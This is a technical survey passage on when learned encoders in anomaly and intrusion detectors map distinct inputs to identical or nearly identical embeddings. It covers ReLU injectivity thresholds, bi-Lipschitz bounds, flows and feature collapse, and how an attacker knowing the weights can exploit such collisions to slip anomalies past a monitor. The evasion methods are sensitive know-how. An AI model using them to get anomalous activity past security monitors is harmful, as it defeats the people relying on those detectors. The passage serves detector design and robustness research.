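$$\Pr\!\left[\lVert u\rVert^2\le\beta\,\frac Dd\,\lVert a-x\rVert^2\right]\ \le\ e^{\frac D2(1-\beta+\ln\beta)}$$

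With D = 32, the chance that a and x land at least ten times closer together than expected (β = 0.01) is below 10⁻²⁵. Even with 10,000 stored normal records, the chance that a given anomaly lands this close to any of them is below 10⁻²¹.

All of this depends on choosing the points without knowledge of the projection. An attacker who knows W can compute u, subtract it, and get an exact collision. Although nearly every projection works well on a set of points fixed in advance, any projection with D smaller than d fails completely on some points. Some defences therefore choose the projection at random and keep it secret. The lemma also gives no guarantee for a trained encoder, because its directions are not random.

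### How the number of inputs affects small changes

So far the attacker's cost has been a total distance. Perturbation budgets for images usually limit the change to each pixel instead, and under that rule a larger d helps the attacker. Suppose the anomaly score is a weighted sum w·x and the attacker may change every input by at most e. The best attack lowers each input with a positive weight by e and raises each input with a negative weight by e, so the score falls by

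$$e\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lvert w_i\rvert\ \le\ e\sqrt d\,\lVert w\rVert$$

The two sides are equal when all weights have the same magnitude. If w has length 1 and the budget is 2/255, the score can fall by up to 0.22 for a 784-pixel image and by up to 3.0 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by 0.008 in both cases.

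The largest possible shift grows with d partly because of how the budget is defined. If the attacker can change each of d inputs by e, the total change can have length e√d, which increases with d. If the total length is fixed instead, the largest possible shift does not depend on d. The growth also does not occur if a few inputs carry nearly all the weight.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extend the argument to deep ReLU classifiers. For small changes, the gradient of the training loss takes the place of w. They prove that the sum of its absolute entries grows like √d in a freshly initialised network, almost regardless of the architecture. They assume that the weights are random and uncorrelated with mean zero, that their variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs per neuron,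 and that each ReLU layer switches off half of its neurons independently of the weights. Standard initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights, but training breaks them.

They therefore tested whether the growth persists in trained networks. They copied pixels to enlarge the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, to sizes up to 256 by 256, and trained similar networks at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew like √d and the networks became easier to fool, although accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Training on attacked images weakened the effect and, at high enough strength, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

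Copying pixels adds inputs without adding information, so the test isolates the effect of input size, but it is artificial. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, shrinking photographs with a true resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, and vulnerability depended on size in much the same way. However, networks trained on attacked images balanced accuracy and robustness better at full resolution than after shrinking. A designer who reduces the input to limit the attacker also discards information that a robust model can use.

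Other theories attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, which they assume spreads fairly evenly over many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not, since neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that researchers have rarely tested the assumptions of the geometric theories in experiments. It is also uncertain whether the √d law holds for anomaly detectors. A detector's score has a gradient too, but an objective such as Deep SVDD's, which pulls normal embeddings together, may shape that gradient quite differently from a classifier's loss.

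Godfrey and colleagues asked what happens when the attacker controls only part of the input. They ran PGD on image classifiers and confined each attack to a random subspace of m dimensions, for example m randomly chosen colour values. The success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac md\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where ε is the budget and p indicates how the budget measures size. For a limit on each input separately, p is infinite and q = 1, so an attacker with half the inputs needs twice the budget. For a limit on total length, p = q = 2 and the attacker needs 1.41 times the budget. At a fixed budget, the success rate dropped substantially only once m fell below roughly 10% of d. The formula follows from a linear model, and it held on three networks, the largest of which was a ResNet50 with 150,528 inputs.

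An attacker can adjust 34 of KDDCUP99's 121 input fields, so the formula would raise the required budget per field by a factor of 3.6. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers do not control a random selection of fields. The score may depend most on the fields they can change, or hardly at all.

### Intrinsic dimension and nearest neighbours

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, connect vulnerability to the way data is distributed around a point. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimensionality at x is

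$$\ell=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If the data fills an ℓ-dimensional surface evenly near x, doubling a small r multiplies F(r) by 2^ℓ, and the formula gives ℓ.

Their theorem concerns moving x in a straight line towards z, its k-th nearest neighbour. For a large enough sample, z becomes the expected nearest neighbour once x has covered slightly more than the following fraction of the distance, provided that the fraction is below one half:

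$$1-(2k)^{-2/\ell}$$

For the 100th neighbour, the necessary change is 41% of the distance at ℓ = 20, 19% at ℓ = 50 and 10% at ℓ = 100. The fraction falls because neighbours become almost equally distant as ℓ increases. At ℓ = 100, the 100th neighbour is only about 5% farther away than the first, so a short step is enough to change their order. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) derives the exact distribution of the necessary change for a finite sample and finds that the change also varies less as ℓ increases.

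This makes a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour vulnerable, but it has little bearing on an anomaly detector that uses distance. Moving 10% of the way towards z may make z the nearest neighbour, but it reduces the distance to z by only 10%. If the nearest stored embedding is 10 units away and the detector accepts distances up to 2, the attacker must move the anomaly's embedding 8 units, whatever the value of ℓ. The theorem also assumes that the data distribution is smooth around x and that data can occur arbitrarily close to x. An anomaly far from all normal data does not meet that condition.

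### Tests of embedding size without an attacker

Neither large nor small embeddings had a consistent advantage in recent experiments. Bright-Thonney and colleagues varied the embedding dimension D from 4 to 32 on photographs, simulated particle collisions and recordings from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. As D increased, their main method did slightly worse on the first two and slightly better on the third. A simpler score, based on the distance to the nearest known class, almost always improved with a larger D. They still recommend keeping D small where possible, because statistical tests need far more data in high dimensions. Their reason is unrelated to attackers, and their advice is the opposite of the MemStream paper's.

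Their method also tests batches of data, while an intruder needs to get only one record past a security monitor. It compares a new batch with a reference batch and estimates whether the new one contains something unfamiliar, even if no single item looks strange. In the LIGO data, for instance, the anomalies overlapped with known signals and stood out only as an excess in that region. The test does not measure how often an intruder's record would pass.

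Patel and Dorigo (2026), in *Learning the Standard Model Manifold*, tested embeddings of 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers on simulated particle collisions. The smallest did worst and varied most between training runs. Results were most stable at 16, and going to 32 added little. Each collision consists of only 14 numbers, so D ≥ d for the two largest embeddings, and the null-space argument no longer guarantees that different inputs share an embedding. But the standard version of the detector, with D = 16, had an AUROC of only 59%, not far above guessing. Removing a constraint that keeps the score from tracking particle mass raised the AUROC to 72%, so embedding size was evidently not the main limit on detection.

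Nobody altered the anomalies to evade the detector in either the MemStream ablation or the *AutoSciDACT* tests, so neither study shows how the difficulty of evasion depends on D. Each LIGO recording in the *AutoSciDACT* tests has 400 numbers, so with a random linear encoder, raising D from 4 to 32 would increase the share of the distance an attacker must give up from about 10% to about 28%. A test on unaltered recordings would not measure that difference.

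## How wide a ReLU embedding must be to separate all inputs

An embedding at least as large as the input can avoid the null space that a smaller one must have, but it can still have collisions because ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For example, a layer with two inputs, two outputs and the identity matrix as its weights computes f(x, y) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(y)). Here D = d = 2, and the matrix alone keeps different inputs distinct, but ReLU maps (−1, −2), (−3, −5) and every other input with two negative numbers to (0, 0).

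Negative inputs are common in practice. MemStream's rescaling, for example, makes any field with a below-average value negative.

### The condition for having no collisions

Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, determined exactly when a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it has no collisions. They start with layers f(x) = ReLU(Wx), without biases. Each row w of W belongs to one neuron, which outputs w·x if positive and 0 otherwise. The layer is injective if and only if, for every input x, the rows with w·x ≥ 0 span the input space, meaning that every vector of d numbers is a linear combination of them. Spanning the space requires at least d of these rows for each x.

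Suppose first that these rows do not span the input space for some x. By the null-space argument, some small change to x leaves their outputs unchanged, and the silent neurons still output zero, so the new input has the same embedding as x.

Now suppose that the active rows at x do span the space and that some input x′ has the same embedding. Every neuron active at x has the same positive output for x′, so w·(x − x′) = 0 for each of these rows. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to a spanning set, so x′ = x. An input whose active rows span the space therefore collides with no other input, however far away. (Neurons with w·x exactly 0 need a slightly longer argument.)

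A computer can quickly check the condition for a single input by calculating the rank of the active rows. Checking every input is much harder because the number of sets of active neurons can grow exponentially with the size of the layer. Puthawala and colleagues leave open whether a fast general test exists.

### Why the minimum is twice the input dimension

For any x where no row gives exactly zero, each neuron is active at exactly one of x and −x. An injective layer must have at least d active neurons at each of these two inputs, so D ≥ 2d.

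A layer of exactly this size can be injective. The simplest example outputs every number together with its negative, each after ReLU:

$$f(x)=\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big),\qquad x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The embedding maps (−1, −2) to (0, 0, 1, 2) and (−3, −5) to (0, 0, 3, 5). Subtracting the second half of each output from the first half recovers the input.

Puthawala and colleagues prove that a bias-free layer with D = 2d is injective only if it consists of d independent rows, each paired with a row pointing in exactly the opposite direction. Ordinary training does nothing to produce such exact pairs, so a bias-free layer of width 2d almost certainly has collisions unless its designer builds the pairs in. Any rows added to an injective layer can be arbitrary, since they cannot create a collision.

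The restriction on the weights does not necessarily make a network worse at its task. Puthawala and colleagues compared restricted and unrestricted versions of a network that generates pictures of faces, using a standard measure of image quality on which lower scores are better. The restricted version did better on one set of photographs (39 against 51) and worse on another (61 against 47). The researchers did not test an anomaly detector.

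### Random weights need a wider layer

Networks usually start training with random weights. The simplest model of a layer at that stage has no biases and draws every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution. Any d rows of its weight matrix span the d-dimensional input space with probability 1, so the layer is injective if every input direction activates at least d neurons, no matter which ones.

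Puthawala and colleagues prove that, as d grows with D/d held fixed, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 for ratios up to about 3.4 (3.3 in the theorem itself) and to 1 for ratios of 10.5 or more. Later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091, and a heuristic geometric calculation put the transition from 0 to 1 at about 8.34.

Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, disproved the figure of 8.34 by proving that the layer is almost always injective above about 7.65. They also predicted that the exact threshold is between 6.6979 and 6.6982. To make this prediction, they treated the number of active neurons as the energy of a physical system and looked for the input direction with the lowest energy. They used methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets, but these methods are not mathematically rigorous.

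*The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, preprint, October 2026) proves that a sharp threshold exists and that the physicists' formula determines it. It also shows that the threshold is at least 4 and less than 7. The upper bound uses exact arithmetic, but the estimate of 6.698 still relies on numerical optimisation. The theorem applies in the limit of large d, so it does not give the probability that a layer with, say, 121 inputs is injective.

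The lower bound of 4 on D/d follows from a classical result on random hyperplanes. If a large random layer has slightly fewer than 2d neurons, some input direction almost certainly leaves them all inactive. In a wider layer of D neurons, we can choose such a direction for roughly the first 2d. This choice doesn't depend on the other D − 2d neurons, so about half of them are active. Injectivity needs at least d active neurons, so (D − 2d)/2 must be at least d, which means D ≥ 4d. Maillard and colleagues had used the same idea without the factor of one half, which gives D ≥ 3d.

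A preprocessed KDDCUP99 record has 121 numbers, so a ratio of 6.698 corresponds to about 810 neurons. MemStream's default of D = 2d gives 242 neurons, and the widest version in its ablation, with D = 5d, has 605. If these were random ReLU layers without biases, the default would be well inside the range where the theory predicts collisions. The wider version would fall between the proven bounds, where only the numerical estimate indicates collisions.

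### How many neurons a typical input activates

A layer can have collisions in a few directions and still keep most inputs distinct. For an input fixed before the random weights are drawn, each neuron is active with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the number of active neurons, A, follows a binomial distribution with D trials. If A is below d, the layer has d − A independent invisible directions at that input.

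When the embedding width D equals the input dimension d, about half the neurons are active, so the embedding's local rank is about d/2. With 121 inputs, small changes in about 60 directions leave the embedding unchanged, even though a random 121-by-121 matrix has no null space.

At D = 2d, the average number of active neurons is exactly d. The distribution is symmetric, so A falls below d as often as it exceeds d, and

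$$\Pr[A<d]=\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{4^{d}}\binom{2d}{d}\right)\approx\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi d}}\right)$$

For d = 121, the chance of exactly 121 active neurons is 5.1%, and the chance of fewer is 47%. When there are fewer, the average shortfall is between six and seven. A random layer of this width would therefore have a handful of invisible changes at nearly half of all inputs.

An attacker who knows the weights can use them to choose the input. One simple choice is the direction opposite to the average of the weight matrix's rows, each scaled to length 1. The dot product of a scaled row with itself is 1, and the sum of its dot products with the other rows is random with standard deviation √(D/d). A neuron is therefore active on the attacker's input with probability Φ(−√(d/D)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The table gives the results for d = 121.

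| Neurons D | Average number active at a fixed input | Chance that fewer than 121 are active there | Expected number active opposite the average row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (d) | 60.5 | practically 100% | 19 |
| 242 (2d) | 121 | 47% | 58 |
| 363 (3d) | 181.5 | below one in a billion | 102 |
| 605 (5d) | 302.5 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 198 |

At D = 2d, this choice leaves about 121 − 58 = 63 invisible directions. A better search may find even fewer active neurons. By the classical formula for random hyperplanes, the probability is exactly one half, for any d, that a random layer with D = 2d has an input direction along which every neuron outputs zero.

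Other researchers had shown that D = 2.1d is very likely enough to recover a given input from the output of a random layer. Puthawala and colleagues tested this proposal using the direction opposite the average row. They took recoverable images of handwritten digits and gradually blended them with that direction. Partway along, fewer than d neurons were active, and infinitely many nearby inputs had the same output. In their simulations, this direction alone ruled out injectivity until D/d reached about 3.5.

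### Which collisions help an attacker

An attacker who needs to match a normal record's embedding exactly benefits only from collisions that involve a normal record. If the rows active on a record span the input space, no other input shares its embedding, even if the layer is not injective elsewhere.

For a random layer, this requirement is much weaker than injectivity. If D = 3d and 10,000 normal records are fixed before the weights are drawn, the chance that any record has fewer than 121 active neurons is below one in 100,000. The layer very probably has collisions, because its width is below the proven threshold range, but almost certainly none of them involve those records. This does not rule out near-collisions, which may be enough for evasion.

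Giving every normal record its own embedding is not enough, however. Suppose that a monitor records x, the number of connections, and y, the change in the number of log messages from the usual level, and that y is always 0 in the normal data. The layer (ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) maps each normal record to (x, 0), so different normal records have different embeddings. But an intruder who switches off logging produces (1, −50), which has the same embedding as the normal record (1, 0). Injectivity on the normal data does not ensure that the layer preserves changes in y, because normal records never differ in y.

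*Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) proves that if a single ReLU layer is injective on a whole region around the normal data, including small changes in directions in which normal records never vary, then the weight vectors of the neurons active at each point of the region must span the input space. Neurons exactly on the border of being active count as active. The same reasoning shows that no point inside the region collides with an input outside it, because the argument only needs the neurons active near the inside point. In the logging example, the layer is not injective even on a small region around (1, 0), since (1, −0.1) and (1, −0.2) collide.

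This protection does not carry over to deeper networks. The two-layer network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so it is injective on the positive numbers. If normal values lie between 1 and 3, the network separates them from each other and from nearby values, but it gives −2 the same embedding as 2.

### What training may change

The calculations for random weights may not hold after training, because training adjusts the weights to the data and usually adds biases. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) tracks these changes in a small classifier for iris flowers. Each flower has four measurements, and the ReLU layer had 10, 20, 60 or 100 neurons. The paper compares the biases that the network learned with calculated biases that would guarantee injectivity over the range of the data.

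Training shifted the biases toward values that keep more neurons active, most strongly in the narrowest layers. Haider and colleagues suggest that this shift compensated for outputs that ReLU had set to zero. They present the result as coming from a single simplified experiment and leave open whether it holds in other settings. A detector's training objective, such as Deep SVDD's, could also affect the biases differently from a classifier's.

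Anyone with access to a detector can measure whether its encoder separates inputs instead of relying on the random model. For a one-layer encoder, they can run each normal record through the layer and calculate the rank of the active rows. If the rank is below d, the record has exact collisions, and the null space of those rows gives the directions in which to look for them.

### Biases and bounded inputs

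With biases, a layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), so a neuron can be active even when w·x is negative. Haider and colleagues prove that the minimum width of 2d still holds for any biases if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, because Wx outweighs b far from the origin.

If the inputs are bounded, D = d can be enough. Suppose every weight row w has length 1 and every input lies within distance r of the origin. Then w·x is never below −r, so biases of r or more keep every neuron active, and the layer acts as a linear map plus a constant. For example, the layer (ReLU(x + 10), ReLU(y + 10)) separates all inputs whose coordinates lie between −10 and 10. Outside that range, it can map different inputs to the same output, as it does with (3, −20) and (3, −10), so a detector that flags (3, −10) also flags (3, −20).

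Smaller biases work if the rows are well spread. Haider and colleagues give an example with three rows in the plane, 120° apart. Without biases, the inputs (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87) have the same embedding. With biases of 0.5, the layer is injective on all inputs within distance 1 of the origin, although it has three neurons and injectivity on the whole plane requires at least four.

Restricting inputs to a bounded region around the origin does not reduce the width a bias-free ReLU layer needs to separate them all. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies its embedding by the same number, so shrinking two colliding inputs by the same factor produces another colliding pair closer to the origin.

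Biases can also make neurons output zero. After standardisation, a record with an average value in every field becomes a list of zeros, so each neuron's output for that record depends only on its bias. At least d biases must therefore be zero or positive, or the average record will have the same output as some of its neighbours.

Puthawala and colleagues state that a layer with biases is injective over the whole input space exactly when the rows with non-negative biases form an injective layer by themselves. However, this condition is only sufficient, not necessary. The layer (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(−x − 1)) separates all numbers, since its first output identifies those above −1 and its second those below. Only the first neuron has a non-negative bias, and without that bias it is ReLU(x), which sends every negative number to 0.

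### Depth, narrow layers and pooling

If a narrow layer maps two inputs to the same output, no later layer can separate them, even if the final embedding is wide. An encoder that starts with a ReLU layer therefore needs at least 2d neurons in that layer to separate all possible inputs.

Later layers do not need to double the width again. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so a second ReLU layer with the identity matrix as its weights passes them on unchanged, though it would lose information if it came first. More generally, the outputs of an injective first layer form a d-dimensional surface in a larger space, and the next layer only has to separate the points on that surface.

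Puthawala and colleagues keep deep injective networks small by following each group of widening layers with a random linear map without ReLU. This map can reduce the data to 2d + 1 numbers, where d is the input dimension, and with probability 1 no two inputs end up with the same output. For d = 121, the width can therefore return to 243 after each expansion, whereas doubling it in each of three layers would give 968.

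The difference is larger for random ReLU layers. Applying the proven bound of 7.65 neurons per input to each layer separately guarantees injectivity in a three-layer network only if the last layer has about 450 times as many neurons as the network has inputs. Maillard and colleagues report later work in which the required width grows only slightly faster than the number of layers. The exact threshold for several layers is unknown.

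An encoder that ends in ReLU needs more outputs than inputs to separate all inputs, however deep it is. Puthawala and colleagues note that an injective ReLU network with d inputs and d outputs would have to produce every possible list of d numbers, which is impossible if its outputs are never negative. One extra output can be enough. For two inputs x and y, a ReLU network with more than one layer can compute (x − m, y − m, −m), where m is the smallest of x, y and 0. None of these numbers is negative, and subtracting the third from each of the first two recovers x and y. A single ReLU layer would need four outputs for two inputs.

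Max-pooling over groups of four keeps one output per group, so a layer needs more than 4d neurons before pooling to have more than d outputs afterwards. The grouping also matters. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together preserve the sign of x, but pooling them in the same group loses it because the larger of the two is always |x|.

### Normalisation and leaky ReLU

Some networks rescale their internal values separately for each input, which can cause collisions at any width. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) give almost the same result, differing only because of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Applied after a layer without biases, it would make a record and one ten times as large practically indistinguishable. After training, batch normalisation avoids this problem because it uses a fixed average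 and spread for all inputs.

The easiest way to avoid exact collisions from ReLU is to replace it with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Different numbers then have different outputs, so a layer with D = d is injective as long as its weight matrix is invertible. Maillard and colleagues remark that this would be enough if formal injectivity were the only goal.

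A detector may fail to distinguish two inputs whose embeddings differ but are very close. For example, a leaky ReLU layer with identity weights that multiplies negative values by 0.01 maps the inputs (−1, −2) and (−3, −5) to (−0.01, −0.02) and (−0.03, −0.05). The inputs are 3.6 apart, but their embeddings are only 0.036 apart, so a detector that tolerates distances of 0.1 will usually classify both the same way.

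## Embeddings that separate inputs but place them too close together

A detector can still be evaded when its encoder gives every input a different embedding, because an attacker only needs an anomalous input whose embedding is close to a normal one. An undetected input can lie farther from the normal data if the encoder shrinks distances more strongly.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

An encoder f is bi-Lipschitz if there are two constants, 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, such that every pair of inputs x and y satisfies

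$$L_1\lVert x-y\rVert\ \le\ \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\ \le\ L_2\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The lower constant L₁ limits how much the encoder can shrink a distance, and the upper constant L₂ limits how much it can stretch one. Suppose the detector accepts x because its embedding lies within τ of the embedding of a stored normal input m. The left-hand inequality then gives

$$\lVert x-m\rVert\ \le\ \frac{\lVert f(x)-f(m)\rVert}{L_1}\ \le\ \frac{\tau}{L_1}$$

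Every undetected input is within τ/L₁ of the nearest stored normal input. For Deep SVDD the limit is twice as large, because its centre need not be the embedding of any input. Any two accepted inputs have embeddings within τ of the centre, so their embeddings are at most 2τ apart and the inputs are at most 2τ/L₁ apart.

Lowering τ tightens the limit but causes false alarms. If harmless variation moves a normal input by up to ρ, its embedding can move by up to L₂ρ, so a detector may need τ = L₂ρ to tolerate all such variation. The limit is then (L₂/L₁)ρ. Multiplying all embeddings by 100 would not change this limit, because it would also multiply L₁, L₂ and the required τ by 100.

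The leaky ReLU layer that multiplies negative values by 0.01 has L₁ = 0.01 and L₂ = 1. With τ = 0.1, an undetected input can be up to 10 away from a normal one, and an attacker can reach that limit. The inputs (−1, −2) and (−7, −10) are 10 apart, while their embeddings, (−0.01, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.10), are 0.1 apart.

A limit on distance rules out evasion only if every harmful input is more than τ/L₁ away from the normal data. This condition may fail, for example when a small crack in a photographed part changes very few pixels.

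### A lower constant for ReLU layers

A bias-free ReLU layer that is injective always has a positive lower constant. Puthawala and colleagues prove that, for a layer with D neurons and weight matrix W,

$$L_1\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{2D}}\ \min_x\ \sigma_{\min}(W_x)$$

Here W_x consists of the rows active at x, and σ_min is its smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which W_x scales the length of any vector.

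Within one linear region, σ_min alone is a valid lower constant, but inputs from different regions can end up closer together than it allows. The layer (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) has σ_min = 1 on both sides of zero, but it maps 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.41 apart. The factor 1/√(2D) accounts for this.

The bound can be very conservative. Applying the same pair of neurons to each of KDDCUP99's 121 fields gives D = 242 and a guaranteed L₁ of 1/22, or about 0.045. With τ = 0.1, an undetected record could be up to 2.2 away from a normal one. A direct calculation for this layer gives L₁ = 1/√2 for any number of fields, which reduces the maximum distance to 0.14. Few layers are simple enough for a direct calculation, and finding the minimum in the formula is difficult for the same reason as checking injectivity for every input.

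Puthawala and colleagues add that the same bound holds for a leaky ReLU layer whose weights meet the condition for injectivity, no matter how small the leak is. The layer in the leaky ReLU example does not meet the condition because it has only as many neurons as inputs.

### An invertible network that ignored most of the picture

An encoder that preserves every detail does not help if the decision uses only part of its output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an image classifier that turns d input numbers into d output numbers and can run backwards to recover the image. The classifier bases its decision on a few of the outputs, one per class, and ignores the rest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its top choice was wrong 29.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the standard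 network ResNet18.

One experiment combined the 1,000 decisive numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 outputs as the first. This method could attach almost any content to any set of outputs, a failure called excessive invariance.

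Most networks cannot be run backwards, so for a ResNet152 they used gradients to search for an image whose outputs nearly matched those of another image. They found the same failure, this time as near-collisions. The network had learned to tell the classes apart, but large visible changes to an image hardly affected its outputs.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards correct predictions, and if a network can make them from a few features, using the others barely lowers the loss. They found that a second classifier trained only on the ignored numbers did better than the original, which showed that those numbers still contained information about the class.

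Their remedy was to train such a second classifier alongside the network, and to train the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the class into the decisive outputs. To test the remedy, they marked each training digit with a pixel whose position indicated the class, and removed the pixel from the test images. The invertible network's error rate was 57.1% after ordinary training and 34.7% with the remedy. When the misleading clue was a background texture, the remedy reduced the error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%.

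This method requires class labels, which a detector trained only on normal data usually lacks, and it only encourages the network to keep features that distinguish the known classes.

### Attacks on flows, which discard nothing

A normalizing flow uses all of its outputs, so there is no ignored part to swap. It computes the anomaly score as

$$-\log\hat p(x)=-\log p_Z(f(x))-\log\lvert\det J_f(x)\rvert$$

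where p_Z is usually a standard Gaussian and J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. Its determinant measures how much f expands volume near x.

Suppose x and y vary independently around 0 in the normal data, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The flow f(x, y) = (x/10, 10y) turns this data into a standard Gaussian. Its determinant is 1 everywhere, so the score depends only on the squared length of the embedding. The input (30, 0.2) has the embedding (3, 2), whose squared length is 13. If the detector raises an alarm above 12, the attacker can evade it by keeping x at 30 and lowering y by 0.2, which reduces the squared length to 9. This small change is enough because the flow stretches y tenfold.

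This flow is bi-Lipschitz with constants 0.1 and 10. To learn a Gaussian from unevenly spread data, a linear flow must shrink the directions in which the data varies a lot and stretch those in which it varies little. The ratio of the constants is therefore high, even though the flow loses no information.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019, *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*) attacked two deep flows, GLOW and RealNVP. They applied PGD to the likelihood and measured the score in bits per dimension, where lower values mean a more ordinary image. For GLOW trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, unaltered test images averaged 3.4. They lowered the score of a pure noise image to 4.2 by changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and judged such values comparable to those of real photographs. They showed this attack only on example images and gave no success rate. It is also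 easy to keep noise "harmful" while altering it, because the result is still noise.

The measurements cover the opposite attack, which makes ordinary images look anomalous. With the same budget, GLOW's average score rose from 3.4 to about 2 million. The score of a RealNVP model trained on faces rose from 2.9 to 24.9 after 50 steps, while random changes of the same size raised it only to 5.8. An attacker could use this sensitivity to flood operators with false alarms, but the measurements do not show how many real anomalies could pass as normal.

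Even without an attack, a flow trained on photographs gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) finds this reversal uncommon in tabular data, the form most network records take. For images, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) shows theoretically that increasing the entropy (roughly, the randomness) of unfamiliar inputs can improve likelihood-based detection. Its method leaves the trained flow unchanged and uses a similarity measure to control the correction, so an attacker might target that measure as well.

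### Feature collapse

Training itself can give different inputs nearly identical embeddings. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes feature collapse as a result of classifiers discarding input information they do not need for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs can then have the same embeddings as familiar ones.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass*, traced one cause in detail. They studied networks whose embeddings feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as inputs move away from the training data. Part of the training loss is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix that lists how similar the training embeddings are to one another. For two embeddings with similarity k, this determinant is

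$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&k\\k&1\end{pmatrix}=1-k^2$$

The loss falls as k approaches 1, so the encoder can reduce it by moving the embeddings closer together. In practice, a noise term keeps the determinant above zero. Deep SVDD's objective also favors embeddings that are close together. In a demonstration with two-dimensional inputs, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a single line, and a point far from both training classes was mapped onto one of them.

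### Residual connections and spectral normalization

Van Amersfoort and colleagues responded with DUE, a model that limits how much the encoder can distort distances. It uses residual connections, which add the input x of each block of layers to the layers' output g(x), so the block computes f(x) = x + g(x). It also uses spectral normalization, which scales down any weight matrix whose largest singular value exceeds a chosen limit. The largest singular value is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, and ReLU never stretches distances, so the normalization limits how much g can stretch them.

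If g stretches no distance by more than a factor L below 1, the block is bi-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x-y\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(y)\rVert\ \ge\ (1-L)\lVert x-y\rVert$$

and the same reasoning gives an upper constant of 1 + L. In other words, g can never fully cancel the difference between two inputs that the residual connection passes on.

The constants of successive blocks multiply, so the guarantee for a deep network can be very weak. For ten blocks:

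| L in each block | Guaranteed L₁ | Guaranteed L₂ | L₂/L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

At L = 0.9, an undetected input could in theory be trillions of times farther from the normal data than ordinary variation reaches. A trained network may perform far better than its guarantee, but in that case the guarantee alone would be of little use for assessing evasion.

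Batch normalisation layers can also undermine the limit by stretching distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained residual networks, so they extended spectral normalisation to these layers, which an earlier method had left unconstrained.

They trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Two existing Gaussian-process methods had AUROCs of 49.8% and 87.6% with an unconstrained encoder, and both had about 96% with the constrained one. However, the unconstrained encoder was a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet. Because the whole architecture changed, the gain cannot be credited to spectral normalization alone.

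*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) showed that the Gaussian process was unnecessary. Its method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to the embeddings and uses the estimated density as the score. DDU trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 97.9% on SVHN and 91.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from other classes. A classifier without spectral normalization, scored by how uncertain its predictions were, had 94.4% and 89.4%. The two methods differ in their scores as well as their encoders, so the improvement can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

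### Why the guarantee does not cover these networks

The argument for x + g(x) assumes that input and output have the same dimension, since otherwise they cannot be added. Image encoders break this assumption. DUE, for example, reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to a 640-dimensional embedding.

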